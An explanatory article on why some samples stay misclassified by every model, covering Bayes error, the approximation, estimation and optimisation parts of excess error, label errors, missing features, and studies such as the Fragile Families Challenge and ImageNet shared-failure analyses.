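# Samples that stay misclassified whatever the model's capacity: irreducible error, wrong labels and structural hardness

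## The lowest possible error and the reasons a sample stays misclassified

In machine learning, classification means sorting cases into a fixed list of classes: a photograph as a cat or a dog, a phone customer as someone who will leave or stay. A classifier is any rule that takes the information available about a case, the input, and returns a class. Each sample in a classification dataset pairs an input with a recorded class, its label. During training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a model (its parameters, or weights) so that the model's answers match the labels in one part of the dataset, the training data. Practitioners keep the rest apart as held-out data and use the error rate there to estimate the error rate on new cases. A held-out prediction is a prediction for a sample by a model that did not train on it.

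People who compare many models on one dataset often find some samples that every model gets wrong, including the largest. A persistent error is a sample that every model in a stated pool gets wrong when it was not in their training data. Sometimes nothing could predict such a sample, but the same pattern also appears when the label is wrong or the training set has too few similar cases.

The model class is the set of classifiers under consideration, limited by architecture, size or computing time. Its capacity is the range of functions its classifiers can represent, which people often measure by the number of parameters. The claim that a sample is unpredictable whatever the capacity applies to every model class, so we start with the best that any classifier could do.

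### The Bayes classifier and the Bayes error

In a problem with two classes, 0 and 1, the conditional label probability η(x) is the probability that the label is 1 given the input x. If η(x) = 0.8, then in a large sample of cases with exactly this input, about 80% have the label 1 and 20% have the label 0. A classifier receives only x, so it cannot distinguish these cases. Always answering 1 is wrong 20% of the time, and always answering 0 is wrong 80% of the time. Choosing between the two answers at random gives an error rate between these values.

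The best rule follows directly: answer 1 where η(x) is above 0.5, answer 0 where it is below, and give either answer where it is exactly 0.5. This rule is the Bayes classifier. At an input x it errs with probability η(x) or 1 − η(x), whichever is smaller, and averaging over all inputs, in proportion to how often each occurs, gives the lowest error rate that any classifier can reach:

Bayes error = E[min(η(x), 1 − η(x))]

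In *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) credit the formula to Cover's 1968 work. With more than two classes, the best rule likewise picks the most probable class, and its probability of error is one minus that class's probability.

The lowest possible error does not depend on the model's capacity. The minimum is taken over every function from inputs to classes, including functions that no computer could store, so only the distribution of inputs and labels sets its value. Even a perfect predictor therefore makes mistakes wherever η(x) leaves the class uncertain. In *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026), the same three researchers explain that knowing this minimum helps distinguish a deficient model from a difficult task. When a model's error is already close to the minimum, training a larger model is unlikely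 to help. Nobody observes η directly on real data, so the minimum has to be estimated.

The lowest possible error depends on what the input contains and how the classes are defined. *Geometrical Complexity of Classification Problems* (Ho, 2003) distinguishes two ways it can rise above zero. First, the classes themselves can overlap. The lower-case letter "l" and the numeral "1" have the same shape in many typefaces, so only the surrounding text can distinguish them. Second, the classes can be well defined but the features insufficient to separate them. The features available for a collection of shells may be enough to classify them by shape, but not by the time of day they were collected or the hand that picked them up. Changing the classifier can't solve either problem. Adding the surrounding text or the time each shell was collected changes x, and with it η(x) and the Bayes error.

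### A running example of 1,000 samples

Suppose we knew η for each of 1,000 samples, which never happens in practice. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that η is at least 0.5 for every sample. Replacing some values of η with 1 − η, such as 0.99 with 0.01 or 0.8 with 0.2, would not change the results below.

| Samples | η | Chance that the Bayes classifier errs | Expected misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
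| 800 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 8 |
| 150 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 30 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25 |
| 1,000 | | | 63 |

The best possible rule misclassifies 63 of the 1,000 samples on average, a Bayes error of 6.3%. The count varies from one set of labels to another with a standard deviation of about 6.7, so 55 or 70 misses would be unremarkable, and a classifier that misses only 55 does not contradict the Bayes error.

If the Bayes classifier answers 1 throughout, the 63 samples it misses are those whose label came out as 0, the less likely label (or, for the last 50, one of two equally likely ones). Their inputs don't distinguish them from the other samples with the same η. If the labels were drawn again for the same 1,000 inputs, the classifier would again miss about 63, but only about 19 of them would be samples it missed the first time: practically none from the first group, 6 from the second and 12 or 13 from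 the third. The 6.3% floor is therefore a property of the distribution, while whether an individual sample is missed depends on its own label draw.

The samples that a perfect classifier misses are a poor guide to which inputs are unpredictable. Eight of the expected misses have η = 0.99, so the next case with the same input will almost certainly match the prediction. About 25 of the 50 coin-flip samples are classified correctly by luck, so a list of errors leaves them out even though their labels are hard to predict.

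In the coin-flip group, η is exactly 0.5, so both answers are equally good, and two classifiers that reach the lowest possible error can miss different samples. Only the 38 expected misses in the first two groups are common to every classifier that follows the Bayes rule. A pool of such classifiers that disagree about the 50 coin-flip samples would therefore show fewer than 63 persistent errors.

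### The part of the error that a better model could remove

Real models sit above the floor. Bottou and Bousquet (2007), in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, divided the excess into three parts, and the division is easiest to follow as a chain of four classifiers. At the head is the Bayes classifier. Next comes the best classifier within the chosen model class, judged on the true distribution. After that comes the member of the class that fits the available training data best, and last the model that the training algorithm actually returns. Each step down the chain costs some error:

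error of the trained model = Bayes error + approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

Approximation error comes from restricting the choice to a model class that may not contain the Bayes classifier. Estimation error comes from using a finite training set, which represents the distribution imperfectly. Optimisation error comes from training that stops short of the best fit to the training data. In the running example, suppose, with invented numbers, that the best model in the class would misclassify 80 samples, the best fit to the training data 98, and the trained model 110. The trained model's 47 errors above the floor of 63 then split into 17 from the model class, 18 from the finite data and 12 from imperfect training.

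More training examples reduce estimation error but not approximation error, which *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) describes as independent of data. A larger model class reduces approximation error but can raise estimation error, because the best member of a larger set is harder to find with limited data. Reducing optimisation error takes more computing time. None of these changes reduces the Bayes error.

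The split is more a way to organise the error than to measure it, at least for large neural networks. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews what theory can guarantee about each part. Much of the theory it covers assumes that training finds the best fit, and therefore that the optimisation error is zero. The results it presents that control all three parts together apply to a special architecture of many small networks in parallel, trained by a specified method. It also describes analyses that limit the size of a network's weights instead of their number, which can give useful bounds even when there are more parameters than training samples. The number of parameters is therefore a rough guide to capacity, and a very large network will not necessarily do badly for lack of data.

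The decomposition splits the error rate and doesn't identify which individual misses are irreducible. If a model misses 110 samples and the Bayes classifier misses 63, the 47 extra misses are a net difference. Where the model disagrees with the Bayes classifier, it gets the samples with the less likely label right and the others wrong, which adds |2η(x) − 1| errors per sample on average. That is 0.98 where η = 0.99, 0.6 where η = 0.8 and zero where η = 0.5. The 47 extra misses could therefore come from disagreeing with the Bayes classifier on about 48 samples with η = 0.99 or about 78 with η = 0.8. In the second case, the model would get about 16 samples right that the Bayes classifier misses. Finding out why a particular sample is misclassified requires other evidence.

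### Why training error cannot show that a sample is irreducible

A large enough network can memorize the answer to any training sample, including an unpredictable one. The unpredictable samples therefore can't be reliably found by training a model and checking which of its own training samples it still gets wrong.

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) is the best-known demonstration that a network can fit random labels. The researchers used CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 for training, and replaced every training label with a random one, so that the images no longer predicted the labels. A small version of the Inception network, with about 1.65 million parameters, still reached 100% accuracy on the training set. It scored 9.78% on the test set, about what guessing among ten classes would give.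 When trained with the same settings on the true labels, the network also reached 100% on the training set, but scored 85.75% on the test set.

The effect also held on the larger ImageNet dataset, which has about 1.28 million training images and 1,000 classes. A bigger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random training labels, and its test accuracy was 0.11%.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that memorisation of this kind needs surprisingly few parameters. For any n distinct inputs, each described by d numbers, there is a two-layer network with 2n + d weights that reproduces any labels whatever. The construction is short:

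1. Project all the inputs onto a line, choosing the direction (d weights) so that no two of them land on the same point.
2. Place one threshold just before each point, which takes n weights. Each threshold belongs to a unit that outputs zero until the threshold and rises steadily after it.
3. Go along the line from left to right and set the output weight of each new unit (another n weights) so that the total is right at the next point. Units further along are still at zero there, so later choices never disturb earlier ones.

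For the CIFAR-10 training set, with images cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, the formula gives 102,352 weights. The small Inception network had about sixteen times as many. The theorem proves only that suitable weights exist, and the experiments showed that ordinary training finds them.

A network of this sort, trained on all 1,000 samples of the running example, can reach zero training error, but it then reproduces every label, including those where the less likely class came up. The lowest possible expected error is still 6.3%. If someone drew fresh labels for the same inputs, the memorised answers would be wrong whenever the old and new labels differed, which happens with probability 2η(1 − η). That gives 16 + 48 + 25, or about 89 expected errors, compared with 63 for the Bayes classifier.

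*Memorization in image classification* (Attri and Guth, 2026) trained 20 networks from different random starting weights on the same randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images. The networks came to agree almost perfectly on the training images. On unseen images, they grew increasingly confident but disagreed with one another, and their accuracy stayed near chance. With true labels, disagreement stayed low on both training and unseen images. What a network memorises about one sample evidently does not generalise to others, which is why samples should be judged by held-out predictions.

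A network's width limits how much it can memorise. In the same study, the width needed to fit random labels rose roughly as the 0.4 power of the number of images under one training policy, so doubling the dataset required about a third more width. A network below that width misclassifies some training samples because it lacks capacity, and widening it would remove those errors.

There is one real exception, and the theorem's condition of distinct inputs points to it. When two samples have identical inputs and different labels, no deterministic classifier can fit both, whatever its size. The least possible number of training errors is easy to count. Group the samples with identical inputs, and in each group subtract the count of the most frequent label from the size of the group. The sum over all groups, divided by the number of samples n, is the minimum training error:

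minimum training error = (1/n) × Σ (group size − count of the group's most frequent label)

With two classes, this means counting the samples with the less frequent label in each group and adding up the counts. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) uses the same total to bound the mistakes of rule lists, which are classifiers made of if–then rules. It treats two samples as equivalent if the same conditions hold for both, even when their raw inputs differ, because a rule list then has no way to distinguish them.

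Conflicts of this kind occur in published benchmarks. In PolicyGuardBench, each label records whether a summary of a recorded series of actions violates a written policy. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) reports 60 groups of identical inputs with conflicting labels in the strict test split, covering 143 of its 11,545 records. Any deterministic predictor must disagree with at least 61 of those labels, or 0.53% of the split. Xiao and Cai do not call these 61 disagreements label errors. Some labels may be wrong, but the summaries may also have left out the detail that distinguished two cases.

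A smaller case is a widely used table of 7,043 telephone customers, where the task is to predict who will leave. Roy (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy*, found 18 combinations of features that occur with both outcomes and derived an accuracy ceiling of about 99.74%. Roy treats this as a sanity check and not a strict bound, because a model can exceed it on a particular split of the data. That caution is right for a test split, which may include only one of two conflicting customers. Over the whole table, though, a model must misclassify at least one customer in each of the 18 combinations.

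Such counts are reliable but give little information about the Bayes error. If all 1,000 inputs in the running example are distinct, the minimum training error is zero while the Bayes error is 6.3%. Photographs are nearly always distinct, so the count is usually close to useless for image datasets. It can also overstate the Bayes error, since a conflict may come from a mistyped label and disappear once the label is corrected.

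### Five causes and their remedies

Ho identified three sources of difficulty in classification: ambiguous classes, complex boundaries between classes, and samples too sparse to determine those boundaries. The list needs two changes to be useful for diagnosing individual failures.

The first is to add wrong labels, which are common among the samples that models get wrong. ImageNet-Hard is a benchmark of images selected because models misclassify them, and *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that 36% of its images have a wrong label, or 44% after a statistical correction. Label errors are easy to confuse with ambiguity, and a dataset can contain many cases of both. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) lists wrong labels in ImageNet alongside overlapping classes and images that show objects from several classes but have only one label. Knowing η would not be enough to tell label errors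 from ambiguity. An η of 0.99 could mean that annotators make a mistake once in a hundred times, or that one in a hundred customers with this exact record really does behave differently. If all eight expected misses in the first group of the running example were annotation mistakes, correcting them would lower the floor from 63 to 55, but if they were real outcomes, only a more informative input would lower it.

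The other change divides Ho's complex boundaries into two kinds. Some are too complex for the current model, but a larger or better trained model of the same kind would capture them. Others can't be captured by any model in the class, or by its training method, even though the labels follow a rule in the inputs. Ho's extreme case is a set of randomly scattered points with fixed labels, where the only way to describe the classes is to list every point. The Bayes error is zero because each label is definite, but no feasible amount of training on other points would help classify a new one. Since a problem can have zero Bayes error and still not be learnable, structural hardness needs its own row.

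The causes can also combine. Ho observes that complex boundaries and sparse samples often occur together, because a longer boundary takes more samples to specify.

| Cause | What is wrong | Where it enters the decomposition | What would remove it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label error | Careful annotators applying the label definition would reject the recorded label | Bayes error, as long as the recorded labels stand | Correcting the label |
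| Ambiguity or missing information | The input leaves more than one label likely | Bayes error | A more informative input or a sharper label definition |
| Underfitting | The model is too small or its training is poor | Approximation or optimisation error | A larger or better trained model of the same kind |
| Scarce data | Too few training samples resemble this one | Estimation error | More training samples of the relevant kind |
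| Structural hardness | The labels follow a rule, but the model class cannot represent it or its training cannot find it with feasible data and computing time | Approximation, estimation or optimisation error | A different model class, representation of the input or training method, where a workable one exists |

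## What to hold fixed before calling a sample unpredictable

Calling a sample unpredictable is a claim about the group of cases that share its input, some labelled 1 and some labelled 0. The sample's own label is already recorded, so no test on a dataset can show that the sample is unpredictable in itself. If the input includes more information, the sample moves into a different group, with a different η. The claim is therefore incomplete until someone states which inputs are available, how the label is defined, and which classifiers are allowed, with how much computing time.

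### How one more feature removes irreducible error

Suppose the 50 coin-flip samples from the running example are phone customers, and the label 1 means that the customer leaves within three months. The company's table does not show whether a customer's contract is about to end. Half of these customers have a contract that ends soon, and they leave with probability 0.95. The other half leave with probability 0.05. The average across all 50 is still 0.5.

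Once the table includes the contract date, the best classifier predicts 1 for the first 25 customers and 0 for the other 25. Its expected misses among these 50 fall from 25 to 2.5. Over all 1,000 samples, expected misses fall from 63 to 40.5, so the Bayes error falls from 6.3% to 4.05%. The customers and their labels are unchanged, and 6.3% was the correct figure for the table without the contract date.

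An extra feature can never raise the Bayes error, because a classifier can ignore it, but even an informative feature may not lower it. Suppose another feature splits the 150 samples with η = 0.8 into 75 with η = 0.95 and 75 with η = 0.65. The best prediction is still 1 for all of them, and the expected misses are still 3.75 + 26.25 = 30. The Bayes error falls only when a feature moves some cases to the other side of 0.5. The lowest possible squared error, which compares the predicted probability with the outcome, does fall in this group, from 0.16 to 0.1375.

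The inputs also need a cutoff date. The day a customer closed the account predicts leaving perfectly, but it isn't known in advance. A customer number has a different problem, because it uniquely identifies each past customer and so makes the Bayes error on the old records zero, but it may not help predict whether the next customer will leave.

### Label definitions and model classes

Ho describes two kinds of class ambiguity, insufficient features and poorly defined classes, which correspond to the first two things to hold fixed. Either kind may affect some cases and not others. For example, a dataset of printed characters may be clear except for a few shapes such as "l" and "1".

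Changing the label definition changes η, just as adding a feature does. Yan and Rahal (2025), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, give the example that whether somebody will have a child involves a different amount of randomness from when they will have one. Likewise, a person's vote at the next election is easier to predict than their vote three elections from now. Where the label is a judgement, annotators may disagree because the definition doesn't settle the case, and a more precise definition can then remove the ambiguity. But a definition that lowers the error can also make the label useless to the people who need the prediction. For example, every phone customer leaves eventually, so the label "ever leaves" has a Bayes error of zero.

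The model class matters, even though the Bayes error does not depend on it, because evidence that a sample is unpredictable usually comes from models that people can train. For example, a whole number determines whether it has an even or an odd number of prime factors, so η is always 0 or 1. But for most numbers with several thousand digits, no known method finds the answer in a feasible time, and a classifier would do about as well by guessing. Time-bounded entropy measures randomness in such cases, where the limit is computing time rather than information.

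### Whether any outcome is random in itself

*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) argues that aleatoric uncertainty (what remains given the inputs) and epistemic uncertainty (what more knowledge would remove) are clearly distinct only within a particular model of the situation, and that the boundary depends on which experiments someone is able to run. Its example is a coin toss, the usual example of pure chance. Someone who knew the full physical state of the coin could predict the result better than chance, so the uncertainty would change from aleatoric to epistemic although the coin is the same.

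Yan and Rahal build a general argument on the same idea. They imagine a perfectly chosen and perfectly measured set of features, x_true, and the true function f* that links it to the outcome:

outcome = f*(x_true) + ε

Only ε is aleatoric. The distance between the current prediction and f*(x_true) comes from an imperfect model, errors in the recorded outcomes used to train it, and features that are missing or badly measured. Better research could in principle reduce all of these. Nobody knows x_true or f*, so nobody can measure ε, and no study can establish how close it has come to the limit.

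The best case for intrinsic randomness comes from physics. Quantum mechanics gives the probability that a radioactive atom will decay in the next hour, but nothing in the standard theory distinguishes the atoms that decay from those that don't. Under weak assumptions, experiments based on Bell's theorem have ruled out hidden variables whose influence travels no faster than light. Some deterministic interpretations survive, but under them no predictor could learn the hidden values. If a label depended on such an event, no earlier measurement would help. Yan and Rahal grant that some outcomes may be genuinely random and that some data may be impossible to collect.

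Both arguments can be right, and we cannot choose between them from a dataset alone. Suppose each case has a hidden number u, independent of x and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the label is 1 whenever u is below η(x). Then x and u fully determine the label, but if u is not recorded, the data have the same distribution as if each label were drawn at random with probability η(x) of being 1. Collecting more samples cannot distinguish the two accounts, so choosing between them requires knowledge of how the labels arise.

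Yan and Rahal go further and claim that predictability can be asserted only after all epistemic error is gone. That seems too strong. If a model already predicts an outcome well, the outcome is at least that predictable. For a fixed set of inputs, the limit on predictability is also a definite number that researchers can try to estimate. The limit over every input that anybody might one day collect remains unknown.

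### What happened when many teams predicted life outcomes

Research on human lives offers some of the best evidence on this question because many teams have worked on the same data. The Fragile Families Challenge of 2017 used a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that the study covered more than 4,200 families and interviewed them six times over 15 years. The competing teams received the data from birth to age 9 and predicted six outcomes at age 15. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* reports that 160 teams took part.

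The organisers scored predictions on held-out families with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predicting the training average for everyone. The best scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for whether a parent had been laid off.

Models with scores this low can make many persistent errors. Eviction was one of the outcomes, and only 6% of the training families had experienced it. A classifier that predicts "no" for every family is right about 94% of the time but wrong about every evicted family. If no model in a pool gives any family an eviction probability above 0.5, they all predict "no" for everyone and miss the same families.

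The failure of 160 teams does not show how much of the error was irreducible. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, went back to the families to find out what the predictions had missed. They split the expected squared error in two:

expected squared error = average variance of outcomes among people with identical inputs + average squared gap between the prediction and the true mean of those people

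They call the first part irreducible error and the second learning error. Learning error covers the approximation, estimation and optimisation errors described in the previous section. A new training method can reduce only learning error. Lowering the irreducible error requires changing the task, by using other features or predicting another outcome.

The team concentrated on school grades, for which the Challenge had supplied 12,942 features and 2,121 training cases. They conducted 114 interviews with 73 people in 40 families, choosing children outside the training set and deliberately including many whose grades were far from the best model's prediction. The main interviewer for each family did not know the predicted or the actual grade. Three sources of irreducible error emerged, and each has a child's story behind it (the names are pseudonyms):

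- **Events after the inputs end.** Bella's father died after the last survey used for prediction, her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school. Charles, who attended an online school, spent the one term that counted working in the basement, where he often played video games. The model predicted a grade average of 3.15 and he reported 1.75.
- **Things nobody asked about.** An elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school every morning during a difficult period at home, and her grandparents supplied an address that got her into a better school. Her average was 3.75, against a prediction of 3.04.
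- **Answers that were too coarse.** Hennessey chose "not very close", the lowest option, to describe her relationship with her mother. The two fought physically, and her mother sometimes threw her out or called the police. Her average was 1.25, against a prediction of 2.71.

These explanations are plausible, but they were made after the fact, and many children do well at school after a parent dies. Direct proof of irreducible error would need children with identical inputs and different grades. With 12,942 features there are none, because even if every feature had only two values, the possible combinations would far outnumber all the people who have ever lived. The interviews show how irreducible error can arise, but the R² of 0.19 still reflects both irreducible error and learning error, in unknown proportions. Lundberg and colleagues also found no short list of extra questions that would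 have improved the predictions much, and nothing in these lives was comparable to the contract date in the phone example.

In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) have since extended the exercise from six outcomes to 484. They trained up to 15,160 models per outcome on half of the families. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the selected model predicted no better than the training average. The highest R² was 0.63, for whether the child's main carer was married to the other biological parent. The full procedure improved on a single-feature regression by only 0.01 in the median case.

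Two of their results concern the inputs and the label definition. A model that predicted a child's height at age 15 from sex alone reached an R² of 0.33. Adding the child's height percentile at age 9 raised this to 0.62, as good as the best of thousands of models. Outcomes that combine several survey questions had a median R² of 0.06, compared with 0.02 for the others, as one would expect if the noise in individual answers partly cancels out. The study used standard methods and a small sample, so newer methods might do better. Cantrell and colleagues suggest models pretrained on many different tables as one candidate.

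In a larger attempt in the Netherlands, 147 researchers used data up to 2020 to predict who would have a child between 2021 and 2023. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for a survey with known outcomes for 1,382 people and for the official registers, which covered almost 6 million residents aged 18 to 45. The measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted births that happened with the share of actual births that the model predicted, and equals 1 for perfect predictions.

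| | Survey | Registers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best F1 score | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Share of people who had a child that the best model identified | 66% | 64% |
| Simulated ceiling for F1 | 0.86–0.94 | 0.88–0.96 |

The two F1 scores aren't directly comparable, because births were more common in the survey sample. But when the researchers tested both models on the same survey respondents, the register model again did no better, despite its very large training set. A simple model that used only respondents' answers about whether they intended to have a child scored 0.64. On the register data, a fine-tuned language model and a transformer trained on life histories both scored 0.57, slightly below the best model, which combined many decision trees. Adding training data beyond about 100,000 people brought only marginal gains. Changing the inputs affected the scores more than changing the model or adding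 people.

The five best models all missed the same 21% of the held-out people in the registers who had a child. These are persistent errors in the exact sense used here, and they may well be irreducible if the models have only the register data. Some could probably be reduced with the survey data, since a question about intentions would have picked out people who were already planning a child.

Sivak and colleagues also tried to estimate how much of the error was due to chance. They simulated people whose age, partnership and intentions were fully known, and drew the month of conception, the survival of the pregnancy and the failure of contraception at random. The highest score a model could reach depends mainly on the share of births that result from contraceptive failure, which they varied from 1% to 17%. On these figures, chance in reproduction would account for very roughly a quarter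 to somewhat over half of the gap between the survey model's score and a perfect one, and for at most about 30% of the register model's gap.

The ceiling depends on current biological knowledge. Genetics or environmental exposure may explain some of the variation that the simulation treats as random, which would raise the ceiling. Random events in health, work and relationships, which the simulation leaves out, would lower it. Predicting much of the variation would take data on individual cycles and cells that nobody is likely to have, so Sivak and colleagues expect it to remain irreducible in practice, which is a more modest and better supported claim than that it is intrinsically random.

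### Experts who can tell identical cases apart

If an expert can distinguish cases with identical inputs, the inputs are missing relevant information. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, turned this idea into a statistical test and applied it to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. Hospitals calculate a standard risk score for such patients from nine inputs, such as blood pressure and pulse. The researchers tested whether doctors used any information beyond those nine inputs when deciding whether to admit or discharge a patient.

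The test pairs patients whose nine inputs are identical and swaps the doctors' decisions within randomly chosen pairs. If the doctors know nothing more than the inputs, swapping should improve their decisions about as often as it worsens them. Among 1,000 identical pairs, a swap would have added errors in 42, removed errors in 2, and made no difference in the rest. A result this lopsided would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. No classifier restricted to the nine inputs can reproduce this result, whatever its capacity, because it must give both patients in a pair the same answer. The doctors' extra information probably includes whether a patient takes blood thinners, which is not part of the score but which a doctor can ask about.

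The decision to admit a patient can affect the recorded outcome, because that outcome includes urgent treatment in hospital. The design reduces this problem, since a different specialist usually decides on the treatment and the outcome also counts discharged patients who return within 30 days, but it doesn't remove it.

Despite their extra information, the doctors were right about 55% of patients, while a rule that admitted everyone with a score above 7 was right about 79%. The doctors admitted 86% of patients to avoid missing almost anyone at risk, whereas the rule missed about a quarter of those who needed care. Comparing accuracy alone would therefore have hidden that the doctors had information that the score left out.

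It is much harder to say which patients benefit from that knowledge. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) found that 2,893 of the patients fell into 669 groups with identical inputs, most with only a few members. The paper therefore used seven larger groups, within which no shallow decision tree should be able to predict much. The doctors' decisions still carried information within these groups, but adding them to the predictions lowered the squared error on new patients only from 0.1442 to 0.1362, a difference within the margin of error.

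The larger groups rest on a definition that makes the role of the model class explicit. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, call a set S of inputs indistinguishable to a model class F if, for every model f in F,

|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α

Here Y is the outcome and α is a small tolerance. The covariance measures how much a model's predictions and the outcome rise and fall together, so within S no model in F predicts the outcome much better than a constant would. If an expert's predictions Ŷ covary with the outcome inside S, a simple regression on them has a lower squared error than any model in F, by at least 4 Cov(Y, Ŷ)² − 2α. This is because the regression's error is lower than that of a constant prediction by Cov(Y, Ŷ)² divided by the variance of Ŷ. That variance is at most 1/4 when Ŷ lies between 0 and 1, which gives the factor 4, and no model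 in F can beat the constant by more than 2α.

One test of this used eight leading algorithms to detect atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of the lung, in 500 held-out chest X-rays. The label was the majority vote of five radiologists, and three other radiologists were compared with the algorithms. All eight algorithms reported atelectasis on 148 images, or 29.6%. The published rates imply that they were wrong on 42 of these, and that the three radiologists correctly judged atelectasis to be absent in 18, 20 and 8 of the 42.

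Those 42 images are persistent errors for a pool of eight strong models, but some of them were evidently not irreducible. The radiologists saw only the X-ray, so the information they used was in the image and the models failed to use it. The radiologists could tell the images apart where the models could not, but they also missed some true cases. Two of them classified 107 of the 148 images correctly and the third 97, compared with 106 for the algorithms. The labels were also radiologists' opinions, so they may favour other radiologists who read images in the same way.

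### A template for the claim

A complete claim of unpredictability can follow this pattern:

> No classifier in [this model class], trained with at most [this much data and computing time], can be expected to label more than [this share] of cases with this input correctly. This limit applies when the classifier uses [these inputs, recorded by this date], the labels follow [this label definition], and the cases are drawn from [this population].

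For the coin-flip customers, the claim is that no classifier of any kind, given the company's table on 1 January, can be expected to be right more than half the time about whether current customers with this record will close their accounts by 31 March. Adding the contract date to the table raises that limit to 95%.

A list of models that misclassified a sample supports only a weaker claim than that the sample is unpredictable. For example, it can show that the five best models in the competition, given the Dutch registers up to 2020, all failed to predict that a particular person would have a child by the end of 2023.

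## Checking that a sample fails across models and sizes

If five copies of one network, trained on the same data with the same settings, all misclassify a sample, the last four add little to the evidence from the first. A useful check needs held-out predictions from models that differ in kind and size, and enough runs of each to tell a consistent failure from a chance one.

### Collecting held-out predictions

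The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Divide the dataset into ten parts, called folds. Train a model on nine of them, predict the tenth, and rotate until every sample has a held-out prediction. This is ten-fold cross-validation.
2. Repeat the whole round several times with a new random division and a new seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the model's starting weights.
3. Do the same for every model in the pool, which should include several families that work in different ways, each in a range of sizes.
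4. For each sample, count how many models miss it, and in how many of their runs.

For the 1,000 samples of the running example, eight model families in three sizes each give 24 configurations. Five rounds of ten-fold cross-validation require 24 × 50 = 1,200 training runs, each on 900 samples. This produces 24 × 5 = 120 held-out predictions per sample, and a sample is a persistent error if all 120 are wrong.

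If all 24 configurations followed the Bayes rule, we would expect between 38 and 63 persistent errors, depending on how much the models agree about the 50 coin-flip samples. Real models also share errors that a better model would avoid. If the pool in our example leaves 70 persistent errors, we can't tell from the count alone which of them a Bayes-optimal classifier would also miss.

Requiring every model to fail makes the result sensitive to weak models. In a two-class problem, adding one run of a classifier that guesses at random would remove about 35 of the 70 persistent errors, even though its guesses contain no information about them. Each model should therefore meet a minimum accuracy to join the pool, and the full distribution of failure counts per sample is worth keeping.

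### Instance hardness

Smith, Martinez and Giraud-Carrier, in *An Instance Level Analysis of Data Complexity*, turned this kind of count into a measure called instance hardness. For a single model h, the hardness of a sample with input x and label y is 1 − p(y | x, h), where p is the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. Averaging over a set L of learning algorithms gives

IH(x, y) = 1 − (1/|L|) × Σ p(y | x, g_j(t, α))

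Here g_j(t, α) is the model that algorithm j produces from training set t with settings α. In the simplest version, p is 1 when the model is right and 0 when it is wrong, so hardness is the share of predictions that misclassify the sample. A sample misclassified in 90 of 120 predictions has a hardness of 0.75, and a persistent error has a hardness of 1.

To choose a diverse pool, the researchers recorded how often each pair of 20 common algorithms gave different predictions, grouped the similar ones, and kept one algorithm from each of nine groups. The nine included a decision tree, a random forest, a small neural network and several rule learners. The researchers trained 28,750 models, using five rounds of ten-fold cross-validation on 64 datasets with over 190,000 samples in total. All nine algorithms misclassified 2.3% of the samples, and at least half of them misclassified 17.5%. Only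 38.3% of the samples were classified correctly every time.

To find out why some samples were harder, Smith and colleagues compared hardness with simple measurements. The best single predictor was the share of a sample's nearest neighbours that have a different label (rank correlation 0.83). Two measures of class imbalance had correlations of 0.52 and 0.44. They concluded that class overlap is a main contributor to hardness.

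That conclusion is plausible for these datasets, but the correlation is partly built in, because three of the nine algorithms predict from nearby samples. The correlation also doesn't show why an individual sample fails. A mislabelled sample inside an otherwise uniform region has neighbours with a different label, but a correctly labelled sample of a rare kind may have them too.

### How many shared failures chance would produce

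If every sample were equally hard and models made their mistakes independently, the share of samples that every model misclassifies would fall almost to zero as more models were added. Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or Impossible*, compared this prediction with results on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. They trained variants of ResNet-18, a standard image network, usually changing one thing at a time, such as the starting weights, the order of the data, the optimiser, the amount of training data or the architecture. The 13 networks in the comparison had an average accuracy of 69.05%.

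| | Expected under independence | Observed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 13 networks wrong | 0.31¹³ × 50,000 ≈ 0.01 images | 14.3%, about 7,150 images |
| All 13 networks right | 0.69¹³ × 50,000 ≈ 400 images | 48.2%, about 24,100 images |

The observed number of shared failures is also well below the maximum, which is the number of errors the best network makes. That network misclassified 28.5% of the images, or about 14,300, and about half of these were misclassified by all 12 other networks too.

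Meding and colleagues call this pattern dichotomous data difficulty, because most images are either "trivial" or "impossible" for the whole pool and only 37.5% fall in between. They found the same pattern in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and in a synthetic dataset of random pixels whose classes differ only in how widely the pixel values vary.

They also compared networks two at a time with a statistic called error consistency:

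κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two networks agree on an image when both are right or both are wrong. If each has 69% accuracy, they would agree by chance on 0.69² + 0.31², or about 57% of images. The measured consistencies, which correct for chance agreement, were around 0.7. This corresponds to agreement on about 87% of images, with each network sharing roughly four fifths of its errors with the other. Changing the architecture lowered the consistency hardly more than small random variations in GPU arithmetic did.

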